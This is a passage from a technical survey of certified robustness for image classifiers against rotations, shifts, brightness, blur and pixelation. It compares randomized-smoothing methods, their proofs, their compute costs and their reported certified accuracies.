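An inner certificate of radius E with noise σ requires Φ⁻¹(pA) to be at least E/σ. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues use E = 0.55 and σ = 0.3, a ratio of 1.83, so the inner pA must be at least 0.967. They estimate pA from 15,000 noisy copies of each rotated image, at a very strict confidence level because many inner certificates must hold at once. To allow for sampling error, about 97.2% of the copies must agree.

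The requirement is stricter on ImageNet. With E = 1.20 and σ = 0.5, the inner pA must reach 0.992. With only 2,500 noisy copies to show this, at most five may disagree. For E = 1.35, the sampling ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 1.34, just too low, and the experiment in that setting used σ = 0.55 instead.

With random angles of standard deviation 30°, the outer vote also needs a pA of about 0.84 to certify a 30° rotation. With 50 rotated copies, at most one (2%) may fail the inner test, while with 200, about 18 (9%) may fail.

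The number of network queries is the number of sampled angles times the number of noisy copies per angle. For CIFAR-10, 50 angles with 15,000 noisy copies each required 750,000 queries per image, which took 90 seconds on a machine with two graphics cards. With 200 angles, the 3 million queries took 351 seconds. An ImageNet image took about 100 seconds with 125,000 queries.

### Ignoring the error

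The simplest of the three methods, BaseSPT, replaces the inner layer with an ordinary network. The additive theorem does not hold, so BaseSPT is only a heuristic defence, but it takes little compute and needs no special training.

Fischer and colleagues tested BaseSPT with 1,000 random transformations per image. For the attack, they drew 100 random angles or shifts and kept the one that gave the undefended model the highest loss.

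| Change | Images | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | BaseSPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| Rotation ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| Rotation ±30° | ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |
| Shift ±4 pixels | MNIST | 99% | 3% | 53% |
| Shift ±4 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 44% | 79% |
| Shift ±20 pixels | ImageNet | 76% | 65% | 75% |

The recovery on rotated images is nearly complete, but both classifiers were tested on the same attacked images, which were chosen to fool the undefended model. An attacker who searched for angles that fool the majority vote could succeed more often.

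Fischer and colleagues also tested whether the radius formula holds in practice for rotations, even though its proof does not apply to them. They computed a radius for each of 30 images per dataset, then tried random rotations within that radius. The label changed for none of the MNIST images, one ImageNet image and 14 CIFAR-10 images.

Adding the circular mask and retraining the network reduced this number to 10. Replacing each pair of successive rotations with a single rotation by the total angle reduced it to zero, but this is possible only in an experiment where the attacker's angle is known. The second interpolation and the lost corners therefore caused the violations, and their effects on small colour pictures are too large to neglect.

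### Estimating the error from data

DistSPT adds the inner layer and chooses E by measuring interpolation errors on sample images. For a given image and random angle, this requires the largest error over all angles the attacker might use. Testing a list of angles would miss those in between, so Fischer and colleagues use interval analysis, which does arithmetic with ranges instead of single numbers. If the attack angle lies between 10° and 11°, its sine and cosine lie in known ranges, and so do the point from which each pixel is read and the resulting pixel value. The final range always contains the true error but can be much too wide. Splitting the attack angles into smaller intervals narrows it.

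The main version of DistSPT uses one E for a whole collection of images. Fischer and colleagues first computed errors for 1,000 images and set E slightly above the largest. They then drew 1,000 images and 8,000 random angles to estimate the share of images for which E bounds the error at 99.9% of the random angles. The Clopper–Pearson bound turns the count of such images into a lower limit on this share, called q.

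A certificate based on E is valid for a random image from the same source with probability at least q. It also gives a weaker guarantee for an individual received image, because that image's original satisfies the bound with probability q. Of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°, DistSPT certified that 91 had the same label as their originals, and those labels were correct.

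The table gives certified accuracy for rotations, measured on 1,000 test images with 99% confidence in each certificate. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows use 200 random angles, and the others use 50. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with ten broad categories. The figures come from a corrected edition of the work, released after a bug was found in the original code.

| Images | E | q | Base classifier, benign | Up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 30° |
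|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 78% | 72% | 68% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 78% | 62% | 56% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 38% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 38% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

On MNIST, the guarantee holds up to 50° for 75% of digits. The median certified radius was 57°, the largest that 200 sampled angles can certify. On CIFAR-10, sampling 50 angles instead of 200 lowers certified accuracy at 30° from 25% to 19%, because the vote then has to be almost unanimous.

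Most of the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet occurs before any image is rotated. An undefended model reaches 91% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet, but the base classifiers trained to withstand pixel noise and rotations reach only 56% and 38%. Certified accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is several times that on ImageNet, although the image size and error bounds are the same. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor is the robustness of the base classifier, not the size of the image, and that any progress in certifying robustness to pixel noise would carry over directly.

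A larger E makes the bound cover more images but also makes the inner classifier's task harder. On Restricted ImageNet, raising E from 1.20 to 1.35 increases the covered share q from 97% to 99% but lowers certified accuracy at 30° from 61% to 50%. In the worst case, every image that breaks the bound is among the certified ones, and subtracting the uncovered share leaves 58% and 49%. On ImageNet with E = 0.95, the uncovered share is 25% and only 12% of images have a certificate for 30°, so the same subtraction leaves none.

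The ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet figures have a more serious weakness. Interval analysis over all attack angles took too much computation for so many large photographs, so Fischer and colleagues replaced the maximum error over all angles with the largest error among ten random ones. They acknowledge that the certificates then formally hold only against random attacks, such as one that tries ten random angles and keeps the worst. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for an angle with an unusually large interpolation error. Fischer and colleagues report that the full calculation gave similar values where they tried it, which makes a large hidden error less likely but does not rule one out. Li and colleagues mark the ImageNet result as a certificate against random attacks when they compare it with their own.

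Another NeurIPS reviewer questioned the idea of a bound over an entire, unknown data distribution but still found such a measure informative. The estimate of q relies on random images from one collection, and sharper pictures from another camera could have larger errors.

The error bound also depends on the interpolation method. Fischer and colleagues repeated the estimate for bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth curve through more neighbouring pixels. On MNIST the bound hardly changed, and they certified 90 of 100 digits at 30°, compared with 91 for bilinear interpolation. On CIFAR-10, the bilinear bound of 0.55 covered only 27% of images under bicubic interpolation, and covering 99% required E = 1.10. On ImageNet, the same coverage required E = 2.50, which is more than the inner classifier can certify. For photographs, the guarantee therefore depends on which interpolation method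 the attacker's software uses.

### A separate bound for each test image

One large E for a whole collection penalizes images with little detail, so a second version of DistSPT computes E separately for each clean test image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it takes 100 random angles, bounds the error at each by interval analysis and sets E to 1.1 times the largest bound. It then uses 400 new angles to estimate how often the error exceeds E.

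The average E fell to 0.34 on both collections and to 0.86 on ImageNet. Since the inner classifier had to tolerate less error, Fischer and colleagues could use weaker pixel noise, and certified accuracy rose. It reached 90% at 30° and 82% at 50° on MNIST. On ImageNet it was 16% at 30° with 200 random angles, again using ten random attack angles instead of the maximum. On CIFAR-10 it was 22% at 30° with 50 angles, and 37% at 10° for a classifier designed for that smaller range.

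The gain was largest for shifts. For shifts of up to 1.4 pixels, replacing the common E with separate ones raised the share of MNIST digits that DistSPT certified from 49% to 85%.

These results have only the distributional guarantee. Computing E for an individual image requires the clean version, which a deployed classifier does not have when an attacker has already rotated the image.

### Working back from the received image

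IndivSPT gives an individual guarantee without assuming that the original resembles a typical image. It bounds the interpolation error over every image that could have produced the received one. The set of such images is too complicated to list exactly, so Fischer and colleagues compute a range of possible values for each pixel of the original.

They illustrate the calculation with a single pixel. The origin is at the centre of the image and pixels sit at odd coordinates, so neighbours are two units apart. Suppose the attacker rotated the image by between 23° and 26°, and we want to know the original value at (3, 3). The received pixel at (5, 1) is one source of information.

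Turning the position (5, 1) back by the possible angles gives a small box, with horizontal coordinates from 4.06 to 4.21 and vertical coordinates from 2.85 to 3.11. The attacker's software must have read the received pixel's value from some point in this box. The true points form a short arc inside the box, which is slightly too tall because interval analysis treats the sine and cosine of the angle as independent.

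The box crosses the line at height 3, so the point lies in one of two squares, each formed by four original pixels. In the upper square, pixel (3, 3) has its smallest weight, about 0.37, at the corner of the box furthest from that pixel. The other three pixels have a combined weight of 0.63 there. Their values are unknown but cannot exceed 1, so together they contribute at most 0.63.

The ranges in the paper imply that the received pixel has a value of about 0.90. Pixel (3, 3) must supply at least the remaining 0.27, so its own value is at least 0.27/0.37, or 0.73. The same reasoning for the lower square gives at least 0.72. Since the point could lie in either square, (5, 1) shows only that the original value is between 0.72 and 1. Combining this with the constraints from the other received pixels narrows the range to between 0.73 and 1.

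IndivSPT repeats this for every pixel and colour channel. It can then run the calculation again, using the new ranges instead of assuming that neighbours may have any value from 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues use ten rounds, though most of the improvement comes from the first few. If the constraints on a pixel contradict one another, no original image could have produced the received one at the assumed angles, so the algorithm discards those angles.

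The remaining steps resemble those of DistSPT. For random angles b, interval analysis bounds the distance between the received image rotated by b and every possible original rotated by the attacker's angle plus b. The inner classifier must be certifiably robust to changes up to that bound, and the outer certificate must cover the attacker's whole range of angles.

Fischer and colleagues tested IndivSPT on MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°. For each digit, the attacker tried 100 random angles and kept the worst one for the base classifier. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of the attacked digits correctly. For 81%, it also certified that the received digit has the same label as the unseen original. Analysing the error took 0.26 seconds per image, and the two-layer vote took 25 seconds.

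Shifts were harder. With attacks of up to one pixel in each direction, accuracy on 100 digits was 75%, and 59% of the digits had a certificate. The error analysis took 14 seconds because the algorithm could rule out fewer of the possible shifts.

Both the mask and the blur are essential, even for MNIST. A pixel that rotated in from outside the frame could have had any value, and only the mask removes this uncertainty. Without the blur, the certification rate drops to 11%.

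The method fails on ImageNet, where estimates of E are around 40. To certify such a distance, even with 100,000 noisy copies, the inner classifier would need noise with a standard deviation more than ten times the range from black to white. Small uncertainties add up over so many pixels. An error of 0.1 in every value amounts to an L2 distance of 2.8 for an MNIST digit but 39 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. In their ImageNet examples, Fischer and colleagues found a pattern of pixels whose values the constraints could not narrow down, although a person could still easily recognize the reconstructed picture.

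## What happens when several transformations are applied at once?

A certificate for one transformation covers only the images that transformation can produce, so separate certificates for brightness and contrast do not protect an image when both change together. The combinations form a much larger set of images, and they can reduce accuracy further. Li and colleagues found that brightness attacks within ±40% left an undefended ImageNet model with 18.4% accuracy. When the attacker could also change the contrast by up to 40%, accuracy fell to zero.

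A smoothed classifier can randomize brightness and contrast at once, but this makes the proof harder because the order of the changes matters. If an attacker adds 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.3 and then doubles the contrast, the result is 1.0, but if the doubling comes first, the result is 0.8. The parameters of two successive combined changes therefore don't simply add. For transformations that interpolate, such as rotation and scaling, each new parameter also multiplies the number of cases to check.

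### Brightness with contrast

Li and colleagues write the combined change as x → e^k(x + b). It adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies the result by e^k, so k = 0 leaves the contrast alone and k = 0.34 raises it by a factor of 1.4. Suppose an attacker applies (k, b) and the smoothed classifier then applies a random change (m, c). The base classifier receives

e^m(e^k(x + b) + c) = e^(k + m)(x + b + e^(−k)c).

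The right-hand side is a single change of the same form, so the transformation is resolvable. It is not additive, because the attacker's contrast change rescales the random brightness shift c by e^(−k). If m and c come from independent normal distributions with standard deviations σ and τ, the attack moves the centre of the noise from (0, 0) to (k, b) and changes the standard deviation of the brightness noise from τ to e^(−k)τ. For example, halving the contrast doubles the standard deviation of the brightness noise.

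The general condition for resolvable transformations still applies, but Li and colleagues report that it leads to intractable expressions. They therefore introduce a second Gaussian with the new spread but the old centre, and bound the effects of the changes in spread and centre one after the other.

The first bound concerns the change of spread. If the attacker lowers the contrast, the brightness noise widens. The worst-case base classifier then gives the top label to a central band of brightness values, which loses probability as the noise spreads out. If the attacker raises the contrast, the noise narrows, and in the worst case the top label occupies the two tails. A label with a share of at least pA under the original noise therefore has at least the following share under the second Gaussian:

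p̃ = 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + pA)/2)) − 1 if k ≤ 0,

p̃ = 2 − 2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − pA/2)) if k > 0.

What remains is a shift of a Gaussian whose spread stays the same, and the additive theorem covers that. If the runner-up has at most the remaining share, 1 − p̃, the label cannot change as long as

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

With σ = τ = 0.4 and pA = 0.99, if the attacker divides the contrast by 1.4, the first bound lowers the share from 0.99 to 0.934, and the second then allows brightness shifts of up to 0.70. If the attacker multiplies the contrast by 1.4, the share falls only to 0.986, but the limit on brightness shifts is 0.58 because the brightness noise is narrower, which makes a given shift larger relative to the noise.

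A useful certificate has to cover the rectangle with k between −k₀ and k₀ and b between −b₀ and b₀. Li and colleagues replace e^(−k) in the last condition with 1 wherever it is larger than 1. The condition then becomes stricter as either parameter moves away from zero, so checking the corners (k₀, b₀) and (−k₀, b₀) is enough. In the example, this simplification reduces the brightness limit at lowered contrast from 0.70 to 0.50. The certificate covers every contrast factor from 0.71 to 1.4 combined with every brightness shift of up to half the range.

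With pA = 0.9, the same classifier could not certify even the contrast reduction alone. The share would fall to 0.76, and Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.71, below the 0.84 that the contrast change requires.

The bound is valid but not the tightest possible, because no single classifier is the worst case for both the change of spread and the shift. The change of spread most harms a classifier that favours a central band or the tails, while the shift most harms one with a flat boundary.

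### Adding blur and shifts

Combining blur and sideways shifts with brightness and contrast changes still gives a resolvable transformation. Brightness and contrast act on each pixel separately, while blur depends only on the relative positions of pixels, which a shift preserves under the idealized reflection padding. Blur, the shift and the combined brightness-contrast change therefore give the same image in any order. When two such combinations are applied in sequence, their squared blur radii, shifts and values of k all add, and only the brightness change needs rescaling.

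Li and colleagues use exponential noise with rate λ for the squared blur radius and Gaussian noise for everything else. A blur of squared radius B can multiply the share of the wrong labels by at most e^(λB). The other changes move the Gaussian noise by a total of D standard deviations, where

D = √((k/σₖ)² + (b/(e^(−k)σ_b))² + (t/σₜ)²)

and t is the distance of the shift. The label is safe if

p̃ > 1 − e^(−λB)(1 − Φ(D)).

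The table gives the results for both combinations. Blur ranges are squared kernel radii and shifts are in pixels. The main results list the MNIST blur range as 1, but the appendix lists it as 5.

| Changes | Images | Ranges | Certified accuracy | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, brightness | MNIST | ±50% each | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Contrast, brightness | CIFAR-10 | ±40% each | 82.4% | 86.8% |
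| Contrast, brightness | ImageNet | ±40% each | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| All four | MNIST | blur 1, shift 5, others ±10% | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| All four | CIFAR-10 | blur 1, shift 5, others ±10% | 58.2% | 77.6% |
| All four | ImageNet | blur 10, shift 10, others ±20% | 32.8% | 61.6% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 70.0% for brightness alone and 63.6% for contrast alone, so contrast accounts for most of the drop to 61.4% when both are applied. This is because the formulas require a higher pA for contrast. With σ = τ = 0.4, certifying a brightness shift of 0.4 requires pA above 0.84, reducing the contrast to 60% requires 0.994, and doing both requires 0.9988. Raising both noise standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy for contrast alone from 58.4% to 65.0%, but benign accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.6%.

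On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified fewer images against all four changes together than against blur or shifts alone, even though they lowered the limit on blur from 16 to 1 and the limit on shifts from 20 to 5. On ImageNet, the blur alone can multiply the wrong votes by e², or about 7.4, and the hardest combination of values in the range requires pA above 0.995. Benign accuracy also falls, because the base classifier has to recognize photographs that are blurred, shifted and recoloured at the same time.

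Attacks on the ImageNet classifiers succeeded less often than the certificates allow. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 68.4% for combined contrast and brightness changes and 47.4% for the four-way combination, respectively 7 and almost 15 percentage points above certified accuracy. Either the bounds are loose or the attacks missed some harmful combinations.

Li and colleagues also tested the four-way classifiers on about 20 kinds of corruption that no certificate covers, such as fog and snow, at the highest severity. Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an undefended model and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet it was 21.9%, between the undefended model's 18.3% and AugMix's 25.7%.

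### Rotation or scaling with brightness

For rotation or scaling alone, Li and colleagues check finitely many transformed copies of the image and use pixel noise to certify the transformed images between them. Let M be an upper bound on the L2 distance from any transformed image in the range to the nearest copy. If every copy gets the same label and has a certified pixel radius R greater than M, every transformed image in the range gets that label too.

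To include brightness, the smoothed classifier adds a random brightness shift with standard deviation σ_b as well as pixel noise with standard deviation σ. The certificate then covers every rotation in the range followed by any brightness shift of up to b₀ if

R > √(M² + (σb₀/σ_b)²),

where R is σΦ⁻¹(pA) for the copy with the lowest pA. An attacker may also perform the rotation imprecisely, leaving an additional pixel error of length up to r. Replacing M with M + r covers this case.

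On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.5 and σ_b = 0.2. A brightness shift of 0.2 then adds 0.25 under the square root. If M were 0.5, the required radius would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, and the required pA from 0.84 to 0.92. Without brightness noise, the pixel noise would have to cover the full distance of 78 that the brightness change moves the photograph.

The table compares the certified accuracies. The last column allows an additional pixel change of L2 length 0.05.

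| Change | Images | Brightness range | Alone | With brightness | With brightness and pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±50° | MNIST | ±20% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Rotation ±10° | CIFAR-10 | ±10% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 64.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | CIFAR-10 | ±20% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | ImageNet | ±20% | 30.4% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| Scaling ±30% | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 51.2% |
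| Scaling ±30% | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

Adding a brightness change lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points in every row. The additional pixel change lowers it by about six points for rotated CIFAR-10 images but hardly at all on ImageNet. The noise level probably explains the difference. The pixel noise for rotated CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same size as the additional change, while the noise on ImageNet was ten times as large.

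On ImageNet, smoothing gave a practical benefit only against combined transformations. Under the strongest rotation attack, the smoothed classifier had 37.8% accuracy and the undefended model 37.0%. Under scaling, the undefended model did better, with 49.8% compared with 36.4%. When the attacker could also change the brightness, the undefended model fell to 21.2% for rotation and 8.8% for scaling, while the smoothed classifiers stayed at about 36%. The smoothed classifiers were only 46% to 51% accurate on unperturbed images, so they were worth using only against the stronger attacks.

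### Why rotation with scaling is so expensive

Adding a resolvable parameter makes the vote harder to win but does not increase the number of queries, because the classifier still needs only one vote per image. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random copies per image both for brightness alone and for the four-way combination.

Rotation and scaling both interpolate, so neither has this advantage. Covering them together requires a grid of transformed copies that pairs every angle with every scale. Li and colleagues give an example with 556 angles for rotation on CIFAR-10. If scaling needed as many steps, the grid would have 309,136 copies. Each copy needs a vote of up to 10,000 noisy samples, so the maximum number of queries per image would rise from 5.6 million to 3.1 billion.

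The grid might also need finer spacing, because an attacked image can lie between grid points in both angle and scale, and the two errors can add up. Halving both spacings would quadruple the number of copies again. Calculating M, the bound on the distance to the nearest copy, takes another 200 transformed images for each gap between neighbouring angles.

Li and colleagues stop sampling a copy as soon as its radius is large enough, and stop altogether when one copy fails, so the number of queries is usually far below the maximum. Even so, certifying an ImageNet photograph for rotation alone took 2,358 seconds on average, and they report no results for rotation with scaling. They argue that combining more than two transformations produces unrealistic images that even people find hard to distinguish. That is a reason to leave out larger combinations, but not rotation with scaling, which happens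 when a camera tilts and moves closer.

### Bounding how fast the vote can change

The two-step proof for brightness and contrast was designed for one formula. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov et al., 2023) replaces it with a numerical method for resolvable combinations in general. The method tracks h, the combined share of the wrong labels, as the attack parameter β moves away from the value that leaves the image unchanged. If h cannot reach one half before the end of the path, the label cannot change anywhere along it.

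The method bounds the slope of h. A small change in β makes some randomly transformed copies more likely and others less likely, at rates that do not depend on the network. The worst-case base classifier mislabels the copies whose likelihood rises fastest. Korzh and colleagues therefore draw many random parameters, sort them by this rate and add up the rates for the top fraction h.

They then bound the slope by a product w(h)v(β), which separates the effect of the current vote from that of the current parameter. Let W be the integral of 1/w, and let V(β) be the integral of v along the path to β. The certificate holds if

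V(β) < W(½) − W(1 − pA).

For an additive transformation with Gaussian noise, w(h) is the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(h), and v is 1/σ. W is then Φ⁻¹, and the condition reduces to the familiar |β| < σΦ⁻¹(pA). Other combinations require a one-time numerical estimate of W and V, which took 3 to 200 seconds in the reported cases. Each image then needs only the usual vote.

The combinations this method adds include gamma correction with contrast. Multiplying x^γ by a factor a, then repeating this with γ′ and a′, gives a′a^γ′ x^(γγ′), which has the same form. The composition itself must be resolvable, although Korzh and colleagues describe the method as covering any composition of resolvable transformations. Gamma correction with brightness is not resolvable, because two rounds of adding a constant and raising to a power do not generally reduce to one.

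The table gives their ImageNet results for 500 photographs, with 1,000 copies of each. The last column gives the results Korzh and colleagues got when they ran the method of Li and colleagues.

| Changes | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Shift ±56 pixels | 49% | 28% |
| Contrast 0.6–1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Brightness ±0.2, shift ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
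| Gamma 0.8–1.4, contrast 0.6–2.0 | 62% | – |
| Contrast 0.8–1.2, shift ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
| Contrast 0.8–1.2, brightness ±0.2, shift ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Contrast 0.95–1.05, brightness ±0.1, shift ±3 pixels, blur 1–3 | 20% | – |

Shifts are additive, alone or with brightness, and for Gaussian noise the two methods then give the same bound. The largest gaps, of 21 and 44 points, must therefore come from the training, the sampling or the way the ranges were applied, not from a better theorem. The 46% cannot refer to shifts of 56 pixels in both directions at once. With the stated noise, such a shift together with the brightness change would require pA above 0.996, and a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies shows only that pA is at least about 0.992.

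For contrast combined with brightness, a numerical bound could have an advantage because it avoids the loose two-step argument, but the gain is small. Li and colleagues reported 61.4% for the same ranges, and *GSmooth* (2022), a method designed for more general transformations, also reached 62% in the comparison by Korzh and colleagues.

Combining contrast with shifts worked poorly. Korzh and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing, which often left the correct label with less than half the votes. Their result of 20% for four combined transformations is also below the 32.8% that Li and colleagues obtained for wider ranges of contrast, brightness and shift.

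The numerical certificates are less rigorous than the closed-form ones in two respects. First, the stated 99.9% confidence covers the random vote but not the errors in estimating W and V, which Korzh and colleagues analyse separately and consider small. Second, they check only a finite grid of end points, and each successful check covers the path to that point but not the parameter values between neighbouring paths. Certified accuracy hardly changed when they used 11, 41 or 101 points per axis, so a large gap between paths is unlikely but not ruled out.

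## How can changes without a formula, such as defocus or pixelation, be certified?

The certificates for brightness, Gaussian blur and their combinations depend on a formula for combining two applications of a change into one. Many common changes have no such formula. Pixelation replaces blocks of pixels with uniform squares, and pixelating a picture twice with different block sizes does not generally equal pixelating it once. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a disc, and doing this twice does not produce a disc. Zoom blur and rotational blur, which imitate a camera that zooms or turns while the shutter is open, have the same problem.

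In place of a formula, researchers have used a network that imitates the change, the directions in which similar images differ, or an image generator, all learned from data. The certificate then covers the learned version of the change, but does not show that the real change behaves the same way.

### Noise inside a network that imitates the change

*GSmooth* trains a surrogate network, which learns from examples to imitate a transformation. The surrogate has the form

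T(x, a) ≈ H(F₁(a) + F₂(x)).

F₂ encodes the image x, F₁ encodes the transformation parameter a (here the severity of the blur or pixelation), and H turns the sum of the two codes back into an image.

The smoothed classifier draws a random parameter b with standard deviation σ₁, then adds a noise vector e, with standard deviation σ₂ in each component, to the sum of the codes F₁(b) and F₂(x). The base classifier therefore receives H(F₁(b) + e + F₂(x)).

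The addition inside the network makes a proof possible. When an attacker applies severity a and submits the result, y, the smoothed classifier computes H(F₁(b) + e + F₂(y)). If the attacker raises a by a small step, F₂(y) moves by J times that step, where J is the derivative of F₂(y) with respect to a. The proof treats this movement as a shift in the noise terms b and e. *GSmooth* uses a linear F₁ of the form A₁b + c, so shifting b by the same step moves the sum by A₁ times the step. Shifting e accounts for the remaining (J − A₁) times the step.

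In standard deviations, the combined shift per unit of a is √(1/σ₁² + ‖J − A₁‖²/σ₂²). Let M* be the largest value of this expression over the attacker's range. Shifting the noise by one standard deviation lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most one and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most one. The label therefore cannot change as long as |a| is below

R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M*),

which is Corollary 1 of *GSmooth*.

If J equals A₁ everywhere, the change is additive inside the network, so M* is 1/σ₁ and the formula is the same as for brightness. The further J is from A₁, the smaller the radius. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 when J equals A₁, 0.45 when the length of J − A₁ is 0.2, and 0.13 when that length is 1.

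For a given vote, σ₁ sets the radius that an additive change would have, and σ₂ determines how much the non-additive part reduces that radius. Raising either noise level lowers M* but also makes the images harder to classify. Across 16 combinations of the two, certified accuracy for rotational blur on CIFAR-10 ranged from 16% to 48%, and medium values of both worked best.

The bound is valid but not the tightest possible. The base classifier's input depends only on the sum of the two noise terms, so one could split the shift between b and e differently. The split M* uses may overstate the effect of the attack.

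### Results for blur and pixelation

The table gives the certified accuracies that *GSmooth* reports. Each corruption has its own severity scale, so the ranges are not comparable across rows. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient-based attack designed for randomized classifiers.

| Change | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
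|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% | – | – |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |

None of the earlier methods in the comparison could certify these four changes. The results are good on handwritten digits but much weaker on small colour pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, at most 30% of images receive a correct certificate. Smoothing still raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by 9 to 12 percentage points over the undefended model.

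The general method certifies somewhat fewer images than a specialized one, where one exists. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, *GSmooth* certifies 65.6% of images, compared with 70.6% for Li and colleagues' rotation-specific method. On MNIST, for rotations of up to 50°, the gap is under two percentage points.

### Does the guarantee reach the real change?

Corollary 1 is proved only for the surrogate. The smoothed classifier can still rigorously use the surrogate to generate its random copies, because the defender is free to choose how to randomize, but the attacker applies the real blur, which the corollary does not cover.

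*GSmooth* assumes that the surrogate's output is always within an L2 distance ε of the real output. It then proves that the certified radius for the real change is greater than R(1 − Aε), where R is the radius certified for the surrogate and A is a constant that depends on the derivatives of the surrogate's layers but not on the classifier.

This is a proof only if ε bounds the error for the image in question at every severity in the range. Errors measured on examples give an average or an observed maximum, which a new image could exceed. *GSmooth* states that its reported accuracies include the correction and that the error has a negligible effect in practice, but it gives no values for ε or A, so readers cannot check how much of the radius the correction removes.

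The proof of the error theorem also appears to have a gap. It compares how quickly the vote changes along the real and the imitated blur, which requires the two blurred images to change at similar rates. But the assumption bounds only the distance between the images, and two curves can stay close while one oscillates rapidly.

A safer correction may be possible because the noise is added inside the network. If F₂ magnifies the difference between two images by a factor of at most L, a surrogate error of ε shifts the noise by at most Lε/σ₂ standard deviations. With pB = 1 − pA, one could subtract this amount twice from Φ⁻¹(pA) before dividing by M*, once for the surrogate's error at zero severity and once for its error at the attacker's severity. This would require proven bounds on L and ε.

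M* has a similar weakness. It depends on both the image and the surrogate, and *GSmooth* searches for it numerically by trying values across the attacker's range and using an iterative method to estimate the size of J − A₁ at each. If the search misses the true maximum, M* comes out too small and the certified radius too large. The confidence bound on pA is conservative, but this estimate is not, and the stated confidence level does not account for its error.

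Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy for every change tested, which is consistent with the certificates. For defocus blur the two differ by only half a point, which *GSmooth* takes as evidence that the bound is tight. However, gradient-based search can miss harmful parameter values, as Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations. When a change has only one severity parameter, an attacker could instead try many closely spaced values. Until someone proves bounds on ε and M*, the certified accuracies for blur and pixelation are estimates of what smoothing can certify, not guarantees against the real changes.

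### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

Randomized Manifold Smoothing, a method by Niazi and colleagues, derives its noise from the training images rather than from a particular transformation. It finds the 500 training images closest to x and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions u₁, u₂, … in which they vary, along with the variance λⱼ in each direction. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ√λⱼ along uⱼ, and no noise in directions in which these neighbours do not vary.

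Dividing each coordinate by √λⱼ turns this into ordinary Gaussian noise. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies in the rescaled coordinates and gives a radius r = σΦ⁻¹(pA). In pixel space, the certificate covers every image

x + v₁√λ₁u₁ + v₂√λ₂u₂ + … with v₁² + v₂² + … ≤ r².

These images form an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions in which the neighbours vary most.

The ellipsoid is wide in some directions but has no width in most. Niazi and colleagues use 100 samples for each certificate, so at σ = 0.5 the radius r cannot exceed 0.75. For their face photographs, the ellipsoid's half-widths at that radius have a root mean square of about 2 in L2 distance. But the ellipsoid spans at most 500 of pixel space's 150,528 dimensions. Changing a single pixel or rounding the values to 8 bits generally leads outside it. It contains a real rotation or defocus blur only if the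 resulting pixel change is a combination of the neighbours' main directions.

The proof also keeps the noise distribution computed at x when the input moves to another image z. A deployed system that estimates the noise afresh for each image would use z's neighbours and add different noise, so the certificate does not cover the label it would return for z. Niazi and colleagues state that they hold the distribution fixed, and they cite earlier work showing that noise which varies with the input can invalidate a certificate. Their result therefore measures how stable the answer is around x under one noise distribution.

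In the smile-detection task, the same σ gives very different amounts of ordinary and shaped noise, so Niazi and colleagues also ran two comparisons with noise whose average squared length matched that of the shaped noise. The table gives certified accuracy on 100 face photographs.

| Noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel noise | 72% | 45% | 45% |
| Pixel noise of matched size | 92% | 80% | 47% |
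| Equal noise along the neighbours' directions, matched size | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Shaped noise | 92% | 91% | 86% |

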